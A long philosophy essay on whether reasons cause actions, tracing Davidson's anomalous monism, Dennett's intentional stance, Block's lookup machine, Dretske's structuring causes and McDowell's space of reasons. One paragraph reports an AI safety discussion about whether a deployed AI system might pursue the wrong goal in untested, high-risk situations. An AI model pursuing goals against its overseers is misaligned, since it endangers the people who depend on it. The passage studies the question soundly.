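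He then used the three principles to argue that mental events are physical events. Applied to Ruth, the argument goes:

1. Ruth notices that her brother has started to play, and this causes the skylight to close.
2. So there is a strict law that covers the noticing and the closing under some description of each.
3. No strict law describes events in mental terms. A law that mixed mental and physical terms would not be strict. Nor could there be a strict law in mental terms alone, because too much that affects the mind, such as a blow to the head, is not itself mental.
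4. So the law is purely physical.
5. A physical law can cover the noticing only if the noticing has a physical description.
6. An event that has a physical description is a physical event. So Ruth's noticing is a physical event.

The same is true of any mental event that causes or is caused by a physical one. Davidson suspected that all mental events do one or the other, but he did not try to show it. He simply assumed the first two principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Issues* reports John McDowell's complaint that the second is a dogma.

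Davidson called his view anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that mental events are physical events, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws apply to them as mental. Davidson's argument uses the absence of laws connecting mental events to brain events as a premise, whereas many supporters of the idea that mental events are brain events, and some of its opponents, had supposed that only the discovery of such laws could support it. On Davidson's view, this noticing of Ruth's is some particular physical event, presumably in her brain, but the argument doesn't specify which one or imply that her next noticing will be of the same physical kind. Knowing the entire physical history of the world would not by itself enable someone to explain why Ruth got up, if "got up" means something she did for a reason.

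Davidson added that the mental depends on the physical, in the sense that two events cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. This leaves open whether an event's mental properties make any difference to what happens, and Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is meant to show that they do not.

### The constitutive ideal of rationality

The controversial premise is that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Davidson accepted that rough ones do. But he distinguished generalisations we can keep refining in their own terms, as physicists do, from those we can make precise only by switching to a different vocabulary. He thought every generalisation linking minds to brains or behaviour was of the second sort, and he began explaining why with the example of measuring rods.

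If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If we measured three rods and this seemed false of them, we might suspect our method of measuring, or wonder whether the rods had bent, but we would find it hard to make sense of the idea that length itself had failed to follow the rule. Davidson calls such a rule constitutive, because it is part of what makes our measurements measurements of length.

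He held that standards of rationality play a similar role for beliefs and desires. We cannot discover someone's beliefs one at a time, because what we take her to believe depends on what else we take her to believe, want and mean. If a man says "that's a shooting star", he may think that some stars are very small and cold, or he may be using the words to mean a meteorite. To decide, we look for the interpretation on which he makes the most sense overall.

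Davidson had seen some of this in an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. They asked people to choose between every pair in a small set of options, then repeated the same pairs in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that nobody remembered their earlier choices. At first, some people chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. They became steadily more consistent without rewards or feedback, and after six sessions they were almost perfectly consistent. More surprisingly, if Davidson took each person's real preference to be the option they had picked most often over all the sessions, there had been almost no inconsistency from the start. He concluded that we readily dismiss an odd choice as a mistake, and that we have to, because we can hardly say what someone prefers unless their preferences are mostly consistent.

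The constitutive ideal of rationality is this standing requirement to revise what we attribute to people so that they come out as broadly reasonable. Nothing in physics corresponds to it. If there were a strict law that anyone in a certain brain state believes that it is raining, then finding the state in Ruth would oblige us to attribute the belief to her, however badly it fitted with everything else about her. But we attribute beliefs according to how well they fit, so the brain state and the belief could always come apart. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the interdependence of beliefs is not enough for this argument, since Davidson thought that measurements of length were interdependent too. Rationality has to make the difference.)

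Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, argues that however much rationality the ideal requires, it will not give Davidson what he needs. He imagines a "cerebroscope", a device that reads brain states in as much detail as we like, and supposes that it finds one particular state whenever someone believes that rhubarb is nourishing. If the ideal requires people to be fully consistent and to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, nobody meets it, and we attribute inconsistent beliefs to one another all the time. So if Ruth's belief about rhubarb conflicts with some remote consequence of her other beliefs, that is no reason to reject the device's reading.

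Alternatively, the ideal might require only the minimum rationality that anything with a mind has. We would then have to respect it, but a physical theory could respect it too. Brian Loar proposed fifteen logical constraints on how the brain is organised, one of which is that nobody who believes that *p* and *q* are both false also believes *p*. A device that detected states organised in this way would never register a belief that fell below the minimum. Jackman concludes that Davidson's argument seems to work only because Davidson switches from one standard to the other.

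The best reply is probably that there is a standard in between. Davidson asked for "a large degree" of rationality and consistency, and said that an interpreter should leave some slack for error. People can break any particular rule of good reasoning as long as the rest of what they think and do makes the lapse intelligible. Suppose the cerebroscope indicates that Ruth believes it is raining, while she hangs out the washing, opens the skylight and tells her brother that it is a lovely dry day. She might be playing a joke on him, but if neither that nor anything else explains her behaviour, we should conclude that in Ruth this brain state is not the belief that it is raining. We could not draw this conclusion from a list of fifteen constraints unless someone could write down in advance everything that might make such behaviour intelligible.

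Davidson could also reply that the cerebroscope's makers must have started by interpreting people in the ordinary way to find out which brain state goes with which belief. He made a similar point about an imaginary talking machine called Art. Even if we understood its physics completely, we would not know what it meant by "whale" until we knew, for example, what it would say about a whale-like object that turned out not to be a mammal.

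This second reply is weaker than it looks. The first people to make thermometers presumably relied on what felt hot or cold, but we now trust a thermometer over our fingers. If the cerebroscope succeeded often enough, we might likewise come to trust it over our own interpretation of Ruth's behaviour. Davidson needs this to be impossible, and his arguments make that plausible but don't establish it. He said himself that nothing he could offer on this point deserved to be called a proof.

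If Jackman is right, the derivation of anomalous monism fails, because it needs the third principle. Causalism does not need that principle, because the 1963 argument requires only that some law covers Ruth's wanting quiet and her getting up. A strict law connecting desires with brain states would serve as well as a law of physics.

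## Explaining machines by beliefs and desires, 1971 to 1991

Davidson thought that we find out what someone believes by looking for the interpretation on which she makes the most sense. That procedure doesn't require her to be human. In 1971 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that people who played chess against computers were doing something similar. He spent much of the next twenty years arguing that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well enough.

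### Three stances towards a chess computer

Suppose you are playing against a chess computer and want to predict how it will reply if you move your bishop. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

Taking the physical stance means working out the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, by tracing the electricity from your typed move to its printed one. Dennett thought this would work in principle but that nobody could do it, because there are too many components to track. People usually take the physical stance only when a fault is obvious, for example when the machine is unplugged or flooded. It is the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown.

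From the design stance, you assume every part works as designed, and you use the program to work out how the computer will respond to your bishop move. You don't need to know what the parts are made of, just as you can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This takes much less work, but the prediction will be wrong if a part fails. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

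From the intentional stance, you assume that the machine is good at chess, and you ask what the best move would be, given its goals, the rules and the information it has. If your bishop move leaves your queen undefended, you expect to lose the queen. Dennett thought it a small step from here to calling the information the computer's beliefs and the goals its desires. You can make this prediction without knowing any electronics or programming, but it can fail even if nothing is broken:

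- The program may have a weakness that its designers missed.
- You may be wrong about what information it has.
- Several moves may be equally good.
- You may not be a strong enough player to find the best one.

A person can switch between stances. Dennett's chess player takes the intentional stance when she plays against the computer, but she could take the design stance to improve the program or the physical stance to repair the machine.

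Someone who takes the intentional stance expects the computer to make a move because it is a good one. Hempel objected to this kind of inference when Dray applied it to Louis XIV, arguing that people often fail to do the sensible thing. Dennett answered that we have grounds for expecting some things to behave sensibly. Programmers have designed the computer to play well, and natural selection has produced animals that mostly do what helps them survive and breed. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go towards the cheese, even if we have never read about experiments on mice.

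Hempel could fairly say that this is the empirical premise he was asking for, but it is a very general one. Dennett was willing to bet that more than nine hundred out of a thousand American mathematicians would say that seven times five is thirty-five. He thought the bet would be just as good for any Martians we could talk to. The bet depends on their being able to do arithmetic and wanting to get the answer right, but not on any law about how their minds work.

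### From useful prediction to belief

Dennett's 1971 definition required only that we can explain and predict the computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs, and he didn't mind if people preferred to call them "belief-analogues". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further, arguing that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, to believe that it is raining is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

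We apply the strategy to Ruth by attributing to her the beliefs and desires that she ought to have, given her situation. She is sitting under a skylight and can hear drops on the glass, so we assume she believes that it is raining. People generally want their floors dry, so we assume she does too, and we predict that she will get up. False beliefs need an explanation of how they arose, but Dennett thought that this explanation would consist mostly of true beliefs. When the neighbour's sprinkler fools Ruth, she is still right that water is hitting the glass and that this usually means rain.

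One objection is that the strategy works on far too many things. Dennett gave the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett replied that this doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't predict already, because we knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

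The thermostat is a harder case, because someone who knows nothing about wiring may find it useful to think that it wants the room warmer. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he pointed out that they would hardly be about heat. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and switch.

Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear them say how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It would also choose its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. With each addition, it can do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and it becomes more natural to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. In Dennett's view, the thermostat and Ruth differ only in degree, though the difference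 is very large.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter rule, which he called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. It is hard to believe that a single physiological explanation covers all these cases and no others, so we learn something when we hear that the animal wanted food in each of them. A thermostat closes its switch by the same short mechanical process every time, so saying that it wants the room warmer doesn't group any cases that the mechanical explanation doesn't already group. This rule seems to me an improvement because it excludes the rain sensor regardless of how much the observer knows about relays.

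Dennett needed to answer the worry that whether a system has beliefs depends on what its observer knows. Robert Nozick had asked him to imagine Martians so clever that they could predict everything we do from the physical stance, as engineers can predict a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on the intentional stance being useful, we would seem to have no beliefs as far as the Martians were concerned.

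Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He or countless other people could have placed the order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't know that these are all ways of ordering 500 shares, they don't understand what is going on, however well they predict each one. Dennett compared this to not noticing that different makes of spark plug fit the same engine.

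### Real patterns

This reply works only if there is a pattern for the Martians to miss. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain what makes a pattern real rather than merely apparent.

Dennett printed six small pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, his program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. It also reversed some of the dots at random, and Dennett varied how many. The bars are almost perfect when 1 per cent of the dots are reversed, but at 50 per cent nobody could tell that there had been bars.

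We can send any picture of this kind by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. But if the picture has a pattern, we can send a shorter message, such as "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Identifying one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, so listing nine exceptions takes 90 bits. A better code can list them in about 70, because there are roughly 2⁷⁰ ways to choose nine dots out of 900.

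| Dots reversed | Expected exceptions | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | about 70 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | about 420 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | about 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | about 820 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | about 900 |

The rule about the bars adds perhaps a few dozen bits to the description. With those included, the description still saves a little space when a third of the dots are wrong, but none when half are. So a pattern can be real even with a high error rate.

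Now suppose each dot records whether Ruth's skylight was open or shut during one of 900 hours, and that we also have the weather records. The rule "shut when it rains", plus a list of the hours when she was out or forgot, may well be much shorter than the full record. But a skylight with a rain sensor would show the same pattern with fewer exceptions. If Ruth has beliefs and the sensor has none, it must be because the belief and desire we attribute to her also predict many other things she would do, such as moving the rug if the skylight jams.

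Dennett's more elaborate example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the future of the grid without error.

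Yet there are also larger patterns. A "glider" is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" is a group that destroys gliders. One could in principle use such patterns to build a computer that would take up around ten trillion cells and could run a chess program. Someone who realised that the cells were running a chess program could predict its next move by working out White's best move. Otherwise she would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Her method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the computer. But she is using a real pattern, in a world where the physical stance never fails and nothing is hidden.

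To find chess moves in the blur, she needs a scheme for matching cells to pieces, but with a complicated enough scheme one could perhaps find a chess game in a bowl of porridge. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a test that measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting.

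Dennett accepted that the same data can contain two real patterns. Suppose Jones and Brown interpret Ella's beliefs differently, and both do well when they bet on her behaviour. They usually agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that if neither does better in the long run, there may be no further fact about which of them was right about her beliefs.

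This has an awkward consequence for Davidson's question of why the trumpet, and not the rain, was Ruth's reason for shutting the skylight. Dennett can say that the two interpretations predict different things. If her reason was the trumpet, she will probably open the skylight again when her brother stops playing, even if it is still raining. But if both interpretations predicted her behaviour equally well over the years, Dennett would have to say there was no answer, whereas most people would think there was one and that Ruth might even know it.

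In a note to *Real Patterns*, Dennett said that he does treat explanation by reasons as causal, and that critics who thought otherwise had too narrow an idea of causes. He compares a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window with the same sign in Tokyo. The sign will draw a bigger crowd where more people can read it, and its meaning matters more than the colour of its lettering. We can test this by changing one thing at a time. This view of causes is close to interventionism and, unlike Davidson's causalism, doesn't require a strict law behind every case.

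Dennett said in 1971 that we treat the chess computer as an intentional system regardless of what it is made of or whether it is conscious. He thought it an advantage of his concept that we could apply it without settling such questions. John Searle later objected that a state that could never be conscious is not a genuine belief.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in the same year as *True Believers*, the American philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, so good behaviour is not enough. His reason had nothing to do with feeling. By "intelligent" he meant roughly that the system has thought or reason, not that it is cleverer than average.

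Block was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He thought that judges were too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

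So Block removed the judge and considered the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. This view is harder to refute than most attempts to define the mind by behaviour. A good enough actor could pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence without being intelligent.

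Block's counterexample is a machine that works like this:

1. Its programmers write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour, and keep those in which the machine's side of the conversation is sensible.
2. The judge types a remark. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the reply that comes next in it.
3. The judge types something else. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything so far, and again prints the next reply.

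Block imagined a machine that could answer any question as sensibly as a person for an hour, just by looking up strings of letters. He said it had the intelligence of a toaster, because people had thought of all its replies in advance.

The usual response is that nobody could build it. Suppose the judge makes just twenty remarks, choosing each from only a thousand. That gives 10⁶⁰ possible series of remarks, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything that fits in a room must therefore produce its answers in some more compact way, perhaps by something that deserves to be called thinking. Dennett made a related point in *True Believers*, where he said that his test looks only at behaviour but still severely constrains what a genuine believer is like inside.

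This is a good reason to take sensible conversation as evidence of thought, but it doesn't save the claim that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. That claim is about what belief is, so an imaginary machine can refute it. If you talked to Block's machine as you would to a person and your predictions came true, Dennett's definition would imply that it had beliefs for that hour. He could accept that, but I doubt many people would agree once they had seen how the machine works.

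Block accepted that a thinker could work differently from human beings. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology turns out to differ from ours as much as one engineer's design differs from another's. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. But he did not think that just any internal process was enough for intelligence.

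### Why the predictions keep working

Even someone who accepts Dennett's account of belief might want to know why his strategy succeeds. Dennett distinguished this question from how to apply the strategy. If astrology worked, he said, we could learn its rules from astrologers and still have no idea why it worked.

The question matters most when a system enters a situation unlike any in which people have watched it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum. Arguments that AI could cause human extinction often say that a system will pursue the wrong goal once people put it to use. If "it has a goal" means only that we can predict its behaviour from the intentional stance, then we have tested such predictions only in situations with no risk of extinction. Shah asked why we should expect them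 to hold when there is such a risk. He thought an answer would need something more, such as details of the system's mechanism or of what its training tends to produce.

The post's author replied that we could require an interpretation to keep predicting well in new situations before we relied on it. Finding one that does would require assumptions about how the system works inside, but the intentional stance would still define what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed.

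Dennett had said something similar in 1971. He thought explanation by beliefs and desires was empty as psychology because it assumes the rationality that psychologists are supposed to explain. When a scientist says that one part of the brain sends another a message, she assumes that something understands the message. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, because she still has to replace the assumption with a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything. So we can use the intentional stance to work out what a mechanism has to achieve, but we still have to find the mechanism.

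### Dretske's structuring causes

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, thought that the mechanism could show why beliefs matter. His book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts from the point that we can ask for two kinds of cause. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) calls them triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause is regularly followed by its effect. A structuring cause makes the triggering cause have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the cursor responds as it does because of how people built and programmed the computer.

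Dretske used this distinction to say what reasons explain. A physiologist can tell us which nerve signals made Ruth's legs move, and Dretske thought that her reasons explain why those signals have that effect. The two explanations do not compete, because they explain different things.

For this to work, what a belief is about must help explain why the belief has its effects. Take Ruth's cat, which likes to sit in the garden and hates getting wet. When the first drops hit the tin roof of the shed, the sound puts the cat's brain into a certain state, S. S indicates rain, in the sense that it normally occurs only when it is raining. At first S has no particular effect, and the cat gets soaked. One day the cat happens to run into the shed when it hears the drops, and stays dry. After this has happened a few times, S makes the cat run for the shed.

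S now makes the cat run because S indicated rain. If S had occurred just as often in dry weather, running would usually have gained the cat nothing, and the link between S and running would not have formed. Learning has given S the job of controlling this movement because of what S indicates, and Dretske says that this makes S a belief. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that, for the cat to run, it must also be in the right motivational state, which for Dretske is its desire. A cat that enjoyed the rain would not have learned to run from it.

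The sensor on the roof also indicates rain, and water on it makes the motor run, but that is because an electrician connected them. She did so because she believed that the sensor would indicate rain, and she would have connected them in the same way if she had been wrong. So what the sensor indicates explains the connection only through her belief about it. The electrician had a reason to make the motor shut the skylight, but the motor has no reason of its own to do so. Dretske also excluded pure instinct. A moth may dive at the sound of a bat because its ancestors survived by doing so, but that explains how the moth came to have the reflex, which it did not learn.

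Dretske also explains how a belief can be mistaken. If a boy throws gravel on to the shed roof, S occurs and the cat runs. Since either rain or gravel can produce S, we might wonder why it is a belief about rain and not about rain-or-gravel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes this as a general problem for such theories, and says that Dretske appealed to function to solve it. S acquired its function by indicating rain, so it fails to perform that function when gravel sets it off. Nobody has to label S, as somebody labels a rain sensor, for it to have this function.

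Dretske's account therefore makes reason explanation causal in a stronger sense than Davidson's. Davidson left open whether a belief's being about rain affects what it causes, while for Dretske the belief causes what it does because it is about rain. Dretske's account does not mention sentience. It requires only that some outcomes make a movement more likely in future, so the cat does not have to feel wet in order to learn. A machine that learned in this way would seem to pass the test as well as the cat does.

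Critics often object that Dretske explains how the link was formed but not what happens now. Once the cat has learned, S would make it run even if the sound was no longer connected with rain. An exact copy of the cat, assembled by chance a moment ago, would also run, although it has never learned anything. Dretske can answer that structuring causes usually lie in the past. The electrician's work still explains why the motor runs, even if she died years ago.

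I think the more serious problem is that Ruth is not much like the cat. She may never have shut this skylight before, and may do it today because her brother just phoned to say a storm is coming. No reward has ever connected that belief with that movement. She put together several things she knew and saw what to do. Dretske could say that learning gave her the concepts she used, and that new beliefs inherit their content from these concepts. But he would then need to explain how those beliefs come to move her in a way that makes sense, which training explained in the cat's case.

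## McDowell's view that reasons explain causally without laws, 1985 to 2006

Ruth shuts the skylight because she sees that she has a reason to, and unlike Dretske's cat, she needs no history of rewards to do so. John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, thought that explanations by reasons differ in kind from those of natural science. He agreed with Davidson that they are causal, but denied that a strict law must cover every cause and its effect.

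In his 1985 paper "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism", which Macdonald quotes in *The Two Natures*, McDowell distinguished two kinds of explanation. One kind makes a thing intelligible by showing that it is, or comes close to being, as it rationally ought to be. The other presents it as an instance of how things generally tend to happen.

Suppose Ruth's brother wonders why she got up. Learning that she gets up nine times out of ten when she hears drops on the glass would help him predict what she will do, but the same could be true of someone like Quinn's man, who turns on radios and sees no point in it. If her brother learns instead that she thought the rain was coming in and wanted a dry floor, he can see why getting up was sensible. It need only be roughly sensible, so he can still follow her reasoning even if she was hasty about the sprinkler.

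Dray had said something similar about Louis XIV. McDowell added that beliefs and desires belong to this kind of explanation, so we can't first find out what Ruth believes and then ask whether her beliefs make sense of what she did. *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality* (McDowell 1998) described both kinds of explanation as ways of fitting things into a pattern. In natural science the pattern is the regular way things happen, while in making sense of a person it is the life of someone who can shape her thoughts and actions in the light of an ideal of rationality.

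McDowell found the same idea in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote in 1956 that to call something knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons". If Ruth knows that it is raining, we can ask how she knows and expect her to have an answer. Richard Rorty took Sellars to be talking only about knowledge, and about who wins an argument. McDowell pointed out that Sellars also applied the word "epistemic" to thinking about a celestial city, which need not involve knowing anything. He concluded that Sellars was talking about thought in general, and that the space of reasons was much the same as Davidson's constitutive ideal of rationality. McDowell calls what we understand through natural laws the realm of law.

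### What causal roles leave out

The "functionalism" in McDowell's title is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this theory, Ruth's belief that it is raining is the state that the sound of rain typically causes and that typically leads her to shut the skylight if she wants a dry floor. Brian Loar, whose fifteen constraints Jackman used against Davidson, held a theory of this kind.

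McDowell objects that causal roles cover only what tends to lead to what, whereas rationality is a matter of what supports what. For example, people who believe that it is raining and that the skylight is open tend to conclude that the floor will get wet, and people who have seen a coin land heads five times in a row often expect tails. A full description of causal roles would include both tendencies without showing that only the first is good reasoning.

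McDowell thought that no fixed set of rules could capture good reasoning, and that a functionalist therefore could not answer by defining a believer as a system that mostly follows such rules. In replies to critics that Willaschek published in *Reason and Nature* (2000), he insisted that thinkers have a standing obligation to examine their own standards, including the standards they use to examine the others. He compared them to sailors who have to repair their ship at sea. A list of rules therefore records what somebody currently takes to be rational, and she might later discover that one of the rules was wrong.

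A functionalist might add that revising one's standards is another causal process, which a longer description could include. Drawing on McDowell's contrast, one could reply that the longer description would cover when people change their standards, but not whether they were right to. Many functionalists would say that a theory of belief need not cover that. But this is defensible only if we can find out what someone believes without judging what would be reasonable for her to believe, which Davidson and McDowell both deny. The two sides fundamentally disagree about this, and the argument about causal roles doesn't settle it.

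Rorty had a different worry, that calling the mental irreducible would make it look mysterious and send philosophers back to the mind-body problem. McDowell thought the mystery came instead from treating the relations between thoughts as a special case of the relations that science finds between material things. Descartes, as Gilbert Ryle read him, made this mistake. Since no material thing seemed special enough to contain these relations, he put them in an immaterial one, in effect giving it ghostly machinery. We have no need to posit such machinery if we aren't looking for machinery when we make sense of people.

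McDowell thought that making sense of people is no less factual than science, so that someone who makes sense of Ella finds out facts about her. He regretted that Davidson had tied his view to W. V. Quine's thesis about translation, which seems to imply that there is no fact of the matter about what someone means. Dennett was willing to accept this implication in Ella's case.

### Laws, not causes, on the other side

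McDowell (2013), in *Naturalismo na filosofia da mente*, the Portuguese translation of a 1999 paper, says we should contrast the space of reasons with what falls under natural law. This leaves room for reasons to be causes, because the idea of one thing causing another is not exclusive to natural science. Rorty contrasted reasons with causes, which McDowell thought was a mistake.

His book *Mind and World* (1994) makes the point in a footnote, which may be why so many readers missed it. *Cogito and Homo sapiens* sets out the two grounds he gives there:

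- **Science is not mainly about causes.** McDowell took this from Bertrand Russell, who thought that the idea of a law-governed process should replace the idea of cause in our picture of science. The equations for a planet's orbit, for instance, relate its position at one time to its position at another without calling either a cause.
- **Causes are not only in science.** It is at least disputable that we stop talking about causes when we start talking about reasons.

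In Willaschek's volume, McDowell said more directly that he followed Davidson's 1963 paper in taking explanations by someone's reasons to be "a species of causal explanations". When a critic asked which theory of causation he accepted, he replied that he didn't need one. He said we learn as young children what it is for one thing to make another happen, along with words like "drop", "break" and "wet", and he saw nothing puzzling about it.

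In 1998, Paul Bartha and Steven Savitt compared McDowell to Descartes, who had trouble explaining how two wholly separate realms could affect each other. They argued that our ability to respond to reasons involves interacting with our surroundings, so it must belong to the realm of law as well as to the space of reasons, and the two are therefore not separate. As *Cogito and Homo sapiens* points out, this follows only if everything that takes part in causal interaction belongs to the realm of law, and McDowell had denied that.

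### Dropping the strict law

Davidson's argument from Ruth's two reasons, the rain and the trumpet, does not mention laws. He brought in strict laws only to answer an objection based on Hume. McDowell kept the argument without the laws. He thought Davidson had already said enough to show that beliefs and desires are causes in their own right, with no need to redescribe them in the language of physics. *Self-Determining Subjectivity* quotes McDowell's complaint about a "scientific hijacking of the concept of causality", by which he meant the idea that all causal thinking must rest on causal relations that physics could describe.

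His other ground was freedom. On Davidson's view, a strict law covers Ruth's getting up when we describe it as a physical event, and she acts freely when we describe it as something she did for a reason. McDowell doubted that the second description could make her free if the first was true. In 1999 he said that the simplest response would be to deny that everything falls under natural law, but warned that this would leave a good deal to explain. By 2006, in his reply to Macdonald, he was "quite happy" to say that some events in nature fall under natural law and others do not, because freedom is operative in them.

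If McDowell is right, anomalous monism, Davidson's view that mental events are physical events, loses its main support, because Davidson's argument for it assumes that causation requires strict laws. If we drop that assumption, we can accept that noticing the trumpet caused Ruth to close the skylight without concluding anything about whether the noticing has a physical description.

McDowell said he was distinguishing two kinds of event, while Descartes believed in two kinds of substance. Ruth is an animal made of ordinary matter. Some events in her life have no description that would bring them under a science of matter, but it doesn't follow that they happen in some other substance.

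### Causing an action by being a reason for it

Three British philosophers of the 1990s, Bill Brewer, William Child and Jennifer Hornsby, also held that reason explanations are rational and causal at once.

Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, began with Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber's wish to be rid of the man unnerves him, which causes his hand to loosen. The wish is a reason for loosening his hold, but its being a reason plays no part in how it causes the loosening. Brewer concluded that someone acts for a reason only if the reason causes her action in virtue of making it rational.

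He applied the same idea to belief. Suppose a woman knows there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that whatever she next comes to believe will make her believe there are twelve children there. She then sees seven girls and comes to believe there are twelve children. Her answer is right, and it came from beliefs that support it. But she would have reached the same answer if she had noticed that it was Tuesday, so she hasn't worked anything out. Brewer thought it wouldn't help if the hypnotist followed her around and always gave her true beliefs, because they would still come to her as hunches.

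He argued that she lacks some grasp of why she is right, but it is hard to say what that grasp consists of. It can't always be knowledge of a rule that she consults, since she would need to know how to apply the rule, and if that took another rule she would never get started. It also can't be just a tendency to go on correctly, because the hypnotist could give her that. Brewer blamed the difficulty on the assumption that all causation is physical mechanism, which implies that any justification would have to come from somewhere else.

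Brewer's own model was perception. When you see a tree in front of you, you also see where it is in relation to you, and you know that stepping behind a wall would hide it. So your experience gives you both your belief about the tree and some idea of how you are in a position to know it. This is plausible for seeing trees, but Brewer said in the same paper that he couldn't begin to extend it to reasoning. He also called "in virtue of rationalization" a placeholder. He therefore said more clearly than Davidson what the right kind of causing must be like, but he didn't explain how anything could meet that description.

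In a 1994 book, Child gave a shorter argument for causalism than Davidson's. Child argued that a reason explanation explains why something happened, and that only a causal explanation can do that. Unlike Davidson's argument, this one would work even if Ruth had only one reason to shut the skylight. But it will not persuade anyone who agrees with Anscombe, who would deny that only causes can explain why a person did something.

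Child also objected to the claim that mental events are physical events. Suppose Ruth hears drops, concludes that it is raining, and decides to get up. If each of these is a physical event, then each leads to the next according to physical laws, and each also gives her a reason for the next. Child asked why the physical sequence should match the reasoning if Davidson is right that no strict laws connect mental and physical events. Davidson could reply that these are two descriptions of the same events, and that neither has to mirror the other. That may be consistent, but it leaves it as a brute fact that the physical sequence is so regularly one we can also describe as sensible.

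Hornsby thought the whole problem came from looking for people in the wrong place. Someone who describes the world only in terms of tiny particles will not find any tables in it, but we don't conclude that there are no tables. Similarly, we will not find anyone acting for a reason if we look only at nerve cells. In her view, everyday talk about objects and about people shares a single idea of causing. One of her examples of an action is Peter's lighting a fuse. We can say that he lit it because he wanted an explosion, and that the fuse burned because he lit it, and "because" does not seem to change from a word about minds to a word about matter.

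### Can reasons move a skylight?

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who thought the mind was a subject for science, reviewed *Mind and World* in the *London Review of Books*. He complained that an unwary reader might think someone had shown that reasons cannot be reduced to anything in natural science, when nobody had. His example was seeing a tree. Light bounces off the tree into our eyes and produces sensations, from which the mind infers that there is a tree. Psychologists are making progress with the details. Fodor asked why learning how this process reliably gives us true beliefs about trees would not also teach us what it is for those beliefs to be justified.

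In his later reply to Macdonald, McDowell concedes much of this. He said he was not claiming to show that the reductive project was impossible, only that it had no motive except faith in the scope of natural science. People think they need the project because they assume that whatever science can't explain must be supernatural. If they gave up that assumption, they could accept reasons without reducing them.

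This is a good answer to someone who wants to reduce reasons because he fears they would otherwise be supernatural. But a psychologist might try to reduce them simply because she is curious about how people reason, and McDowell gives her no grounds for expecting to fail. His argument about causal roles still shows that describing what tends to happen doesn't yet explain why it was sensible, but it doesn't show that no future science could do both.

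Fodor also asked how something outside the realm of law could make anything happen. This begs the question against McDowell, because it assumes that causation requires laws. But we can raise a similar objection without making any claim about the nature of causation.

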